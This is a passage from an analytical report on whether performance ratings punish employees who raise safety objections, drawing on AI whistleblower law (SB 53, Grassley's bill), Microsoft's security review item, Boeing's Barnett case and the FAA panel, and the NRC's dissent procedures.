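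A sudden fall in ratings after a report helps the employee's case, particularly if the work did not change. If the decline began before the report, that helps the employer, as Lawson's missed sales targets helped PPG. But the earlier record can be misleading if the employee had been objecting for years, as Baig says he had. His low ratings before the SEC complaint might show that Meta already had honest doubts about his work, or that it was already punishing him for his earlier objections.

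The best guide to what a company would have done if an employee had not spoken up is often how it treated colleagues with similar performance. At PPG, a court could check whether other salespeople who missed as many targets kept their jobs. Comparisons are harder among AI researchers because few do the same work. Calibration records could help by showing what rating the manager first proposed, who changed it and what reason they gave. An employee normally sees these records only if a lawsuit gets far enough for the lawyers to demand them.

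The source of the evidence matters too. PPG could count Lawson's sales, but a man Lawson had reported was scoring his market walks. The meta-analysis by Thomas and colleagues suggested that managers' opinions can differ widely from an employee's output, so a court has good reason to trust a missed target more than a poor score from someone the employee has reported.

An employer's explanations can also be used as evidence against it. If Hendrycks is right that Ba repeatedly changed his reason, a jury might conclude that none of the reasons was the real one. If a review lists the warning itself as a fault, as Baig alleges his ratings did and John Barnett alleged his did at Boeing, the employee has little left to prove at the first step.

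### What California's SB 53 added in 2026

Kim first has to persuade the court that his warnings were reports of illegal conduct, because warning of a danger is not enough. His lawyers connect his warnings about bombs and bioweapons to a federal law on weapons information, and those about Grok's racial bias to a state policy on AI and to consumer protection law. It is debatable whether a reasonable employee would have thought that xAI was breaking those laws.

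SB 53, a California law on the most powerful AI models, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

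The employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The threshold for a catastrophe is high, at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). An engineer who warned that a model would leak users' messages would probably not qualify, even if the warning was sound.

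Since 1 January 2026, developers covered by SB 53 with annual revenue above $500 million have also had to run an internal reporting channel that employees with a safety role can use anonymously. The company must give whoever files a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. SB 53 uses the same two-step test as *Lawson*. SB 53 does not require anyone to check the later ratings of people who use the channel.

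Ba dismissed Kim two weeks before the governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and more than three months before it took effect, so Kim sued under the older sections of the Labor Code. Even if SB 53 had been in force, it would have covered only some of what he reported. He joined the safety team full-time in July 2025, so his warnings in January, when he ran research tools, might not have counted. His later warnings about bioweapons would have fit the law well, but his report on racial bias probably would not have, unless he could connect it to a catastrophe or to a violation of SB 53.

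### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has considered a broader rule but has not enacted it. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been before the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions since 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the proposal, called the defense bill the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

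By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A later House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), is dated 8 December. The whistleblower amendment can become law through this bill only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

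Grassley's bill would protect employees and independent contractors at AI companies who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. That is a lower bar than catastrophe, the standard in SB 53, and courts have decades of experience applying it under a law that covers federal employees. An employee could report to a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress. The bill uses the contributing-factor test, and an employee who won could get their job back and twice the pay they lost.

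An undefined phrase in the bill could undo some of this. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger but does not define an appropriate response. An engineer might have to prove both that the model was dangerous and that the company had handled the warning badly. A company that held one meeting about the hacking test could argue that it had responded and that the engineer therefore had no protection.

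Courts have also not settled whether employees can recover unvested stock, and Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention such stock explicitly. At a company that pays as much in stock as OpenAI does, double back pay that covered only salary could leave out most of what a dismissed researcher lost.

The bill bans dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting, harassing or "in any other manner" discriminating against an employee for making a protected report. It does not list low ratings or smaller bonuses, so an engineer who kept the job but lost the bonus would have to rely on the "any other manner" clause.

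## Microsoft: making security part of every employee's review

The law helps an employee only after a manager has given a punitive rating. A company can act earlier by changing what managers reward. Microsoft tried this in 2024, when it added security to every employee's performance review. Former employees had said that the company paid and promoted people for new features. Microsoft has since done much security work, but most of its published figures measure effort. Rewarding security work also does little by itself to help someone who objects to a launch.

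### Andrew Harris and the login weakness

Andrew Harris worked on a Microsoft team that responded when hackers attacked the company's most sensitive customers. In 2016, while trying to explain a break-in at a technology company, he found a weakness in a Microsoft product that people used to sign in once for nearly all their work programs. An attacker who had already broken into a customer's own server could steal a key and use it to forge the digital tokens that prove who a user is. The attacker could then enter the customer's cloud accounts as almost anyone and leave little trace.

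Harris told ProPublica in 2024 that he first went to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws the company needs to fix. The center declined to act because an attacker would first have to get into the customer's server, which its staff considered the "security boundary". Former employees said the term had no formal definition at the time.

He then asked the product team to tell customers to turn off the single sign-on feature until Microsoft had a permanent fix. "Everyone violently agreed with me that this is a huge issue," he said, but they disagreed just as strongly about fixing it quickly. By his account, product manager Mark Morowczynski gave several reasons:

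- A public warning would alert attackers to the weakness.
- Federal employees would have to sign in a second time to reach cloud services, without the smart cards that federal rules required them to use.
- Microsoft might lose a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract.
- Microsoft would give up an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to sign in twice.

The first two are objections a careful engineer might reasonably raise. The other two are commercial, and Harris recalled Morowczynski calling the outcome "a business decision, not a technical one." Morowczynski did not return ProPublica's calls.

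After the security firm CyberArk published the same weakness in 2017, Harris raised it again with the response center, the product team and his own supervisors. The next year, he and a colleague realised that forged tokens also defeated multifactor authentication, the extra step of entering a code from a phone. He helped the New York Police Department turn off the feature, and in August 2020 he left for CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. Four months later, news broke of the SolarWinds attacks, in which Russian hackers had used the weakness to steal data from federal agencies, including the one that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the feature.

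Microsoft did not dispute the details of Harris's account. A spokesperson said that the company's assessment of the weakness had received several reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus." CyberArk's experience gives this some support. Before publishing, the firm described the weakness to a private group of about ten researchers from various companies, and the other members were dismissive. Microsoft's experts may have made an honest mistake that many outsiders shared.

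Their incentives would have made that mistake easier. Former employees told ProPublica that product managers' pay depended on releasing new products and features that brought in revenue. Nate Warfield, who worked at the response center for four years from 2016, said people earned promotions for "the next new shiny thing in Azure", Microsoft's cloud business, not for fixing security bugs. Former Google employees made much the same complaint about launches.

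ProPublica does not report that anyone gave Harris a low rating. He was a recognised expert, and he kept his job while raising the same problem for about three years. But the people who could fix the weakness had little to gain by doing so, and he knew of nobody outside the line of management he could turn to. "There is no inspector general-type thing" at Microsoft, he said. Three people who had worked with him confirmed his complaints but asked for anonymity because they feared professional repercussions, so Harris's freedom to object may not have been typical.

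### The order to put security first

Another break-in led Microsoft to change its reviews. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major cyberattacks, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said a series of decisions pointed to a culture that "deprioritized" security investment and careful risk management. It advised the chief executive to hold senior officers accountable for reform and to consider putting new features on hold until security had improved substantially.

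Satya Nadella, the chief executive, responded in May 2024 with a memo to all staff, *Prioritizing security above all else*. He told employees who had to choose between security and another priority to "Do security", even if this sometimes meant putting it ahead of new features. He also said that security would affect decisions on hiring and rewards.

Bill Gates had given Microsoft staff almost the same order in 2002, telling them to choose security over adding features. Nadella's version differed mainly in its link to pay. Former employees told ProPublica that product teams became more responsive at first after Gates's order, but that the response center's influence faded over time. By the time Harris raised his concern, staff had been under instructions to put security first for well over a decade.

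### How security entered the review

In August 2024 Kathleen Hogan, then Microsoft's head of personnel, announced a "Security Core Priority" for every employee. Employees had to set a security priority and discuss their progress with their manager in reviews called Connects, held two or three times a year. Part of the priority was the same for everyone, and employees could add a second part about their own role. In her memo, which GeekWire published, Hogan wrote that the priority was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise" and told staff to "speak up".

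Every employee had to answer the question "What impact did your actions have in contributing to a more secure Microsoft?" Warren's *Every Microsoft employee is now being judged on their security work* quotes an internal guide that calls security impact "a key input for managers in determining impact and recommending rewards". A poor answer could affect promotions, pay rises and bonuses. But Microsoft did not tell GeekWire how much the answer could change anyone's pay, and "key input" could mean that it decides a rating or only that it breaks a tie.

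Warren also reports that Microsoft expected technical staff to consider security from the start of a project, follow established practices and make products secure by default. An employee can do all three without disagreeing with anyone. Hogan's instruction to speak up covers objections, but her memo contains no guidance on how to rate an employee whose warning delays a release.

Microsoft removed the question in November 2025, after a little over a year, along with a similar question about diversity. It gave employees a simpler form about their results, how they achieved them, recent setbacks and future goals. Employees must still set "at least one goal focused on security", according to a Verge article that Digitpatrox reposted as *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*. But an employee who chooses a narrow goal, such as finishing a course, no longer has to account separately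 for anything else they did or failed to do about security.

In April 2025 Microsoft restricted internal transfers for employees with poor ratings and barred people who leave because of poor performance from returning for two years, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft tightens reins on staff with stricter performance policy* (2025). These rules apply whatever the reason for the rating. If a manager gives an engineer a poor rating for objecting to a launch, the engineer will find it harder to move to another team.

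### Executive pay

Microsoft also tied its leaders' pay to security. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that one third of the "individual performance" part of their annual bonuses would depend on a board committee's review of their security work. The committee would consider an independent outsider's opinion. Fintool's *Judson Althoff*, a summary of one executive's pay for the 2025 financial year, shows that half of the cash bonus depended on financial results and half on goals in three areas, including security. If the three areas counted equally, security decided a sixth of the cash bonus.

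Before the new formula applied, Nadella also asked the board to reduce his 2024 cash bonus because of his personal accountability for security, and it paid him $5.2 million instead of $10.66 million, Fortune (2024) reported. His total pay that year was still more than $79 million, about $71.2 million of it in stock, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The reduction lowered his total pay by roughly 6%.

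The formula puts less money at stake. A sixth of a $10.66 million bonus is about $1.8 million, or around 2% of Nadella's pay that year. An executive who cared only about money would still have had good reason to favour growth. Stock could in theory provide a stronger incentive for security, since a serious breach might lower the share price, but Microsoft's shares rose 106% between the disclosure of the SolarWinds attacks in December 2020 and ProPublica's report in 2024.

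### What Microsoft has measured since

Microsoft publishes progress reports on its Secure Future Initiative (SFI), the wider security programme it began in November 2023. In its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), the company said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security. It had a little over 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers at the time, so this was up to a third of its technical effort.

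Later participation figures are also high. About 50,000 employees had used the company's security academy by April 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by November, 95% of employees had completed the latest security course and engineers' attitudes to security had improved by nine points since early 2024. More than 99% of full-time staff had completed a mandatory course by the following July.

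Microsoft has moved more slowly on the 28 objectives it grades itself on. CIO Dive reported the April 2025 figures, and the later ones come from Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

| Date | Reached target | Nearing completion | Significant progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| November 2025 | – | 5 | 12 | 17 |
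| July 2026 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 18 |

Some of the work has clearly closed routes that attackers use. By July 2026, 99.97% of combinations of users and devices at Microsoft were protected by sign-in methods that resist phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. The company had also removed public access to more than 732,000 resources and fixed more than 550,000 serious flaws in open-source software, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). The number of fixes is harder to interpret than the sign-in figure, because it will rise if engineers work harder but also if there are more flaws to find, and AI tools now find them much faster.

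Microsoft gave no count of successful attacks in its November 2025 or July 2026 announcements. Even a falling count would be hard to interpret, because attackers change their methods and some break-ins stay hidden for years. A specialist writing in Practical 365's *Practical Protection* found it "difficult to say from the outside" whether the initiative was working, and wrote that pay was "supposed to be" tied to security.

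A fall in breaches also wouldn't show that performance reviews had caused it. Microsoft changed its reviews at about the same time as it reassigned thousands of engineers, appointed security chiefs for each engineering division and began weekly checks by senior leaders. Any of these could have had a larger effect than the reviews.

Microsoft removed the question in November 2025, which allows a crude test of its effect. In the company's 2026 staff survey, the statement "I prioritize addressing security challenges in my role" scored 88, the highest of any item and one point more than in the previous survey, according to HR Grapevine's *Microsoft employees report stronger engagement but weaker manager support* (2026). So staff said they prioritized security at least as much without the separate question. The remaining goal may have been enough, or the question may never have had much effect.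 Staff may also have given the answer they knew their employer wanted.

### Credit for security work and protection for objectors

If the engineer in the invented case had worked at Microsoft in early 2025, they could have answered the security question by describing the argument for finishing the hacking test and quoting Nadella's order and Hogan's instruction to speak up. A manager who wanted to lower the rating because of the delay would have had to explain why the engineer was wrong to follow the chief executive's written instructions, and other managers could have asked for the same explanation in calibration. The best reason for a universal item is that, without one, the engineer has only a personal opinion that safety should count.

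The manager would still have decided how much credit to give the answer. If the test had found nothing, the engineer would have had little "impact" to report, and a colleague who had fixed forty minor bugs would have had a much better answer. An item like Microsoft's is therefore likely to produce more fixes and training, which nobody objects to, without making it much safer for employees to oppose a launch.

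The security requirement can also become a formality. If 99 out of 100 people complete a course, completion doesn't help a manager tell those 99 apart. One employee said the diversity requirement, which worked in the same way, had seemed "completely insincere and performative". Microsoft recognises a related problem with its security rules, and wrote in its September 2024 report that engineers tend to "work-around" requirements that slow them down. The company therefore tries to make the secure way of working the easier one.

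A launch in 2025, when the security question was still in use, suggests that Microsoft could still put schedules ahead of security concerns. The company added a coding model from xAI to GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. An unnamed employee told The Verge that it did so after "a rushed security review" and with "a coerced and unwilling engineering team". The article includes no reply from Microsoft on this point, and one angry employee may not have known how thorough the review was. If the account is accurate, Microsoft went ahead with the launch despite a whole team's reservations.

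The item might have helped Harris more through its effect on other people. A product manager who had to report a contribution to security would have had some reason to welcome his fix, but could also have turned it down and reported a different improvement. An order to put security first would not have settled the dispute with the response center either, since its staff did not accept that the weakness crossed a security boundary. Harris needed someone with authority over the product team to reconsider the decision, and a review form can't provide that.

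Microsoft employees surveyed gave their managers strong scores for inviting different perspectives, which is a little evidence of how managers receive disagreement. But the score for clear feedback fell four points to 79, and the score for coaching people through daily challenges fell five points to 76. A security goal depends on feedback and coaching because the manager and the employee have to agree on what counts as a contribution.

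Microsoft develops AI models, so its AI staff had to answer the security question too. But they had to describe their contribution to "a more secure Microsoft", which fits a warning about stolen passwords better than a warning that a model could help criminals attack someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their review criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether either has a similar item for safety. The definition of impact in Anthropic's job adverts comes closest, but an advert does not oblige a manager to give anyone credit for a delayed launch.

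## Boeing: a rating marked down for written warnings

Quality managers at Boeing can point to federal regulations that require aircraft makers to document defects, while an AI engineer who argues for delaying a release often has no rule to point to. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, still got a low rating in 2014, and his lawyers say the review faulted him for reporting violations by e-mail. Boeing settled the case in 2025, so no judge decided whether the rating was a punishment. In 2024 a panel of experts found that Boeing managers could still harm the careers of engineers who certify aircraft on the government's behalf. Boeing employees now report far more concerns, but that doesn't show that they can do so without hurting their ratings.

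### The defects Barnett reported

Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years and moved to South Carolina in November 2010. His account is in the *First Amended Complaint*, which his lawyers, Turkewitz and Knowles, filed with the US Department of Labor in May 2021. A travel news site published a copy in 2024.

In August 2014, according to the complaint, Barnett found that floorboard fasteners were shedding titanium slivers up to three inches long onto wiring and electrical boxes, where they could cause a short circuit. A manager told him to let it go, because removing the ceiling panels to clean up would cost too much and might damage them. In 2016 Barnett found that 75 of 300 emergency oxygen bottles had failed to fire. He also objected when colleagues closed the files on 176 missing defective parts without finding out where the parts had gone.

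The lawyers say the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found his complaints valid. They also say Boeing explained not analysing the oxygen failures first by saying the bottles were already empty, then that handling had damaged them, and later that a large investigation was under way.

### The review of July 2014

The review followed a dispute about paperwork. Boeing's procedures require a separate form for each part removed after it has passed inspection, so that quality staff can check whether the removal undoes an earlier inspection. In June 2014 production managers wanted to use a spreadsheet instead. Barnett checked the spreadsheet for an earlier aircraft on which they had done this and found it blank, although production staff had told him they had removed at least 25 parts. He refused by email. That month he also complained to Boeing's corporate ethics office about his senior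 manager, and the office upheld the complaint.

The same manager reviewed him in July. The lawyers quote these passages:

- Under "Delivers Results", Barnett scored 2 out of 5. The manager wrote that he needed to learn to deal with people face to face "instead of using e-mail to express process violations."
- The manager wanted him to "find a way to work through issues and the grey areas."
- His knowledge "gets in the way at times when issues arise", and he sometimes reopened matters that seemed settled.

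His overall score was 15, below the 18 needed for a satisfactory rating. In September the manager told him by e-mail that putting process issues in writing was one of the things that "brought your score down."

Boeing also gave Barnett a 60-day improvement plan, dated 15 August. He learned of it on 12 September, when 28 of the 60 days had passed. The plan told him to "stop using e-mail to argue or stress a point or quality requirement." Barnett replied that his managers wanted nothing in writing so that they could deny knowing about problems. He added, "I will conform!" but kept objecting until he left.

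The manager may have had a defensible reason. Boeing records defects in a dedicated software system, so a manager could want every defect recorded there and still prefer to settle arguments in person. But in the spreadsheet dispute, the official record itself was in doubt, and Barnett's e-mail kept a record of his objection.

The lawyers had a strong incentive to quote the most damaging lines. They acknowledge that the rating was also based on a claim that Barnett did not get along with his peers, which he called a false rumour. They also say that his rating fell from 40 to 16 after he opposed a programme that let mechanics approve their own work, but they don't say when it fell. If it fell before the July review, that review lowered it by only one more point.

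The manager's e-mail would have helped to show that Barnett's warnings were a contributing factor in the rating, but he had 90 days to file a claim under the law that protects aviation workers. He filed on 16 January 2017, two and a half years after the review, so his lawyers had to argue that the review was part of an ongoing pattern of hostility. An employee who waits to see whether a bad rating does lasting harm can easily miss such a deadline.

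### Blocked transfers and a settlement

Barnett tried to move to other jobs at Boeing. In 2016 he was one of two finalists for a post in New Orleans, and the hiring manager told him his expertise was a perfect fit. She then turned him down, saying she wanted different skills. The personnel department said she wanted experience with government contracts, although the new advert didn't mention such experience. Boeing later gave a third reason to OSHA, the agency that first handles retaliation complaints.

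Managers in another division also chose Barnett, his lawyers say, but soon learned that "John Barnett is not going anywhere." His years of low ratings fit poorly with the possibility that the factory refused to release him because it needed an experienced manager.

In October 2016 Barnett complained that Boeing had blacklisted him and asked for an investigator from outside South Carolina. Boeing instead gave the case to the local personnel department, which found the complaint unsubstantiated. In January 2017 he heard that his name was on a list of 49 "Quality Managers to get rid of". A list that long suggests hostility to quality managers in general, or a plan to cut jobs, as much as a grudge against Barnett. He went on medical leave that month and retired on 1 March, about ten years earlier than he had planned.

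OSHA dismissed Barnett's complaint in November 2020, according to WeMoral's *John Barnett*. A news report copied on the forum SkyGoFly dates the dismissal to 2017. It quotes an internal OSHA e-mail that gives the reason as a lack of evidence that anyone had violated the underlying laws. Barnett took the case to a Department of Labor judge. He died by suicide in March 2024, during a period when he was giving testimony.

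His family then sued Boeing over his death, and the company settled before answering the lawsuit in court, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Family of Boeing whistleblower settles lawsuit with aircraft maker*. Boeing agreed to pay at least $50,000 over the death and kept the wider terms confidential, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The company denied that its actions had contributed to Barnett's injury or death. It also said it had acted "several years ago to review and address the issues" he raised, which responds to his warnings about the aircraft but not to his claims about his performance review. In the retaliation case, the US Department of Labor lists a single order, in which a judge approved a settlement on 26 August 2025.

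Boeing faced a similar accusation in April 2024, when a union complained that two engineers who monitored safety practices for the FAA had received "identical" negative evaluations in 2022 after raising concerns, according to Fortune (2024). One of them challenged the evaluation through Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting channel. The company investigated but said it could share the findings only with the FAA, KION reported. It also said it had zero tolerance for retaliation. Identical evaluations are suspicious if the engineers did different work, but a manager who honestly disapproved of how both had handled the dispute might also have rated them alike.

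### What the expert panel found

Congress ordered a wider review of Boeing in 2020, after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. The FAA convened an expert panel in March 2023, and the panel reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with people at Boeing and the FAA, from line workers to a member of Boeing's board.

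On this question, outsiders have never had access to a frontier AI lab's staff and files comparable to the panel's access at Boeing. But Boeing's lawyers had briefed some interviewees beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel relied mainly on what people told it, and does not report comparing the ratings of employees who raised concerns with their colleagues' ratings.

The panel found that managers who decided on ratings, pay, promotions and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports, including some from their own part of the company, which made some employees hesitate to report. Employees also doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous, and preferred to tell their manager. The panel could not confirm that managers then recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Many employees were therefore taking concerns to the person with the most influence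 over their rating, possibly without leaving a record anywhere else.

The panel's most specific findings about careers concern "unit members", the more than 1,000 people at Boeing who approve designs, inspect parts and witness tests on the FAA's behalf. They must do this work independently of Boeing, although Boeing pays them. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them, and the panel concluded that the new structure was better but "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur", particularly through salary and furlough ranking, which affects who loses work when Boeing makes cuts.

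Some unit members said their bosses had treated them differently or changed their assignments. Some engineers still answered to their old supervisors in practice. A supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). None would take decisions on pay or furlough ranking away from company managers. The closest is for Boeing and the FAA to consider removing supervisors from the annual audit.

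### Why the power matters even if no manager uses it

Suppose a unit member has to decide whether to pass a doubtful test result, and failing it would delay a project that matters to the manager who ranks them for furlough. If one manager in ten would punish an engineer for failing it, and engineers can't tell which one, engineers under all ten have a reason to pass it. If they all do, the manager who would have punished them never has to, and investigators will find no retaliation.

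The FAA would also struggle to detect the problem, because an approval looks the same whether the engineer was convinced or afraid. The problem hurts fair managers too, because an engineer who marks a test as failed and later ranks low may suspect them of retaliation, with no way to settle the matter. A low furlough ranking may do no visible harm until the company cuts jobs, perhaps years later, when it would be very hard to connect the ranking to a particular test.

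Whoever sets these engineers' pay needs to have seen their work to do it well. Boeing now has unit members report to engineering leaders with long experience of certification and safety, according to its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report*. These leaders probably have less at stake in any one project's schedule, but they still work for Boeing. An AI company would create the same conflict if the managers responsible for a release rated the safety testers who could block it.

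### What Boeing changed

Boeing no longer assigns a Speak Up report to the direct manager of the person who filed it. It has also trained report handlers in confidentiality, and employees can track their reports on a private page. The assignment rule addresses part of the panel's criticism, but the panel worried about investigators anywhere in a manager's reporting chain, and the rule could still allow the direct manager's boss to investigate. The direct manager may still write the employee's next review.

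Safety had only a small weight in executives' bonuses when the panel examined them. In 2022, operational performance made up 15% of the target for the annual bonus, and product safety made up a third of that, or 5% of the target. The company paid out 116% of the target that year, so an executive with a $100,000 target would have received $116,000, of which $5,000, or about 4%, was for product safety. Since 2020, the board has been able to take back bonuses from executives whose misconduct or negligent supervision compromises safety.

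The panel noted that the formula might have changed for 2023. Boeing says in the web update of its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* that it judges both executives and employees partly on safety and quality measures, but it doesn't give their weights. A larger weight could make executives more receptive to warnings but, as at Microsoft, would do less to protect the people who give them.

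### More trust, more defects or more publicity?

Speak Up reports were already increasing before a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in early 2024, according to Boeing's *2023 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2023). They rose much faster afterward. The figure for early 2024 comes from Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024), and the last two figures come from the 2025 report and its update.

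| Period | Change in Speak Up reports |
|---|---|
| Year covered by the 2023 report | Doubled from the year before |
| January and February 2024 | Up more than 500% on the same months of 2023 |
| All of 2024 | Up 220% on 2023 |
| 2025 | Nearly four times the 2023 level |

Boeing credits encouragement and growing trust for the rise in reports. AirInsight's *The Daily Boeing* (2024) asked whether the early surge instead reflected a rush of concerns after the accident. Publicity appears to explain part of it. If reports in 2023 were spread evenly through the year, employees filed them at more than six times the 2023 rate in the first two months of 2024, and at no more than about 2.6 times that rate in the other ten. But reports did not return to their 2023 level, and the 2025 total was up to 25% higher than the 2024 total, so something more lasting than the accident must have contributed.

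The rise in Speak Up reports could reflect trust, but Boeing also made the tool easier to use and trained nearly 160,000 employees to spot and report hazards. Some employees may have used Speak Up for concerns they would once have taken to a manager, which would raise the count without any new concerns. Trained employees could also find more defects even if the aircraft were no worse.

Boeing could distinguish between some of these explanations with data it probably already has. If a growing share of the employees who file reports gave their names, that would suggest trust. The share of reports that lead to a repair would show whether employees were finding real defects.

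Its surveys of unit members are better evidence about pressure than the number of reports. The share who said they had experienced interference in the past year fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. In 2024, 67% of more than 900 people responded, so more than 50 people still said someone had interfered with their work. Levin reported in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence in a 2021 FAA survey, but those complaints are broader than interference, so that figure isn't comparable with the later ones.

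For 2025, Boeing reports a statistically significant improvement since 2022 but gives no percentage, so outsiders can't tell whether interference rose or fell after 2024. The response rate fell to 62%, and the people most afraid of their managers may be among those who did not answer. Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026) reports that 79% of employees in the latest company-wide survey were proud to work there, up 12 points from the previous survey. But people can be proud of their employer and still worry about what a written warning would do to their rating.

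## Two US agencies that give dissent a formal place

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, can require a senior manager to answer a technical objection in writing. An agency rule bars managers from holding the objection against them in a performance review. Some employees who objected still believed their reviews suffered, and in 2018 the agency's staff could not tell how offices enforced the rule. The State Department also gives its diplomats a protected channel for disagreeing with policy, but in 2025 it made fidelity a criterion for promotion. At both agencies, the objector's supervisors still write the evaluation.

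### How an objection moves through the NRC

NRC employees can object formally at two stages. While a document is a draft, someone who worked on it can file a non-concurrence. Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion (DPO). The engineer in the invented case, who objected before the release, would have filed a non-concurrence.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) describes a version of the process in which the employee writes down the concern and the employee's supervisor comments on it. The manager responsible for the document then records a response, and the official due to sign the document, rather than anyone independent, decides what to do. All this happens on the document's normal schedule, so filing a non-concurrence doesn't by itself allow more time.

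A DPO gets a more thorough hearing. The NRC (2023) procedure has six steps:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement with managers, which should settle most cases.
2. The employee submits a form that explains the agency's position, the alternative and the likely consequences of ignoring it. The employee can also nominate members of a review panel. Managers and contractors may file too. The agency doesn't accept anonymous DPOs, but a manager can submit one for an employee who wants confidentiality.
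3. The official who runs the programme screens the form and may try to broker an informal settlement.
4. A panel, normally of three people, investigates. One comes from the employee's list, if there is one. The chair is a senior official, usually from another office, and can't be the employee's boss or the boss's boss. The other members should have no authority over the employee.
5. The panel advises the head of the office that produced the disputed document. That person, or a deputy, makes the decision and explains it in writing.
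6. The employee has 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. Contractors can't appeal.

The panel is supposed to ignore the employee's motives and qualifications, which helps anyone with a reputation for being difficult. But the head of an office can reject the panel's advice about that office's work. Critics also doubt the panels. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* describes a dispute over whether the Palo Verde nuclear plant could run for up to 62 days with one emergency generator out of service. Managers appointed one of the objector's candidates and chose the other three members, and a majority sided with management. The managers may have been right about the generator, and the panel did make 18 observations about how the agency had handled the request. Under the current rules, one of the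 three panel members would normally be the objector's nominee.

The procedure is slow. The NRC aims to decide a DPO within 135 business days and an appeal within 77. Including the 15 days allowed for filing an appeal, a case could take 227 business days, or about 45 weeks, even if everyone met their targets. An employee with an annual appraisal would probably have one before the case ended.

NRC managers must ensure that appraisals "do not reflect negatively" on anyone's use of the DPO programme. They can still take action over an unrelated matter, such as poor work on another project. OpenAI's exclusion for performance management isn't limited to unrelated matters. But the NRC's appraisal rule applies to people who use the formal programme. Most disagreements should end at the first step, in informal discussions that nobody has to record. An employee who gets a low rating after such a discussion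 would find it harder to invoke the rule.

Employees can prepare a DPO during working hours, and managers must consider recognising people whose objections prove valuable. In 2008 the agency created a Team Player award to encourage diverse views, and some employees who had filed non-concurrences received it. In 2016 the agency broadened the award to recognise people who represent its mission and values.

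### Did objectors' appraisals suffer?

In 2010, after some employees said they had received lower ratings for filing non-concurrences, the inspector general's auditors read all the available appraisals of the filers they had identified, for the periods just before and after each objection. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have never published a comparison like this.

Three of the 17 filers the auditors interviewed had received a lower score in the period after they objected. The auditors found nothing in the appraisals that linked the lower scores to the objections, but this is weak evidence that the two were unrelated, since a manager who knows the rule is unlikely to write down a breach of it. The audit also does not compare the filers with colleagues who hadn't objected. If one in six NRC employees scored lower than the year before, about three of the 17 would be expected to do so even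 if objecting had no effect.

The figures in a later survey look much worse. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that, in a 2013 survey of employees who had filed non-concurrences, 75% said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed a promotion and 25% described verbal abuse. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

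The 75% may not apply to everyone who answered. Six, five and two people out of eight would produce 75%, 63% and 25%, but no number out of eight would produce 32%. The first four figures could therefore describe a small subgroup, such as those who reported some kind of harm. The article gives no response rate or number of respondents. It mentions that the inspector general had substantiated several claims of poor reviews, but the 2010 audit had confirmed only that scores fell and had not confirmed why.

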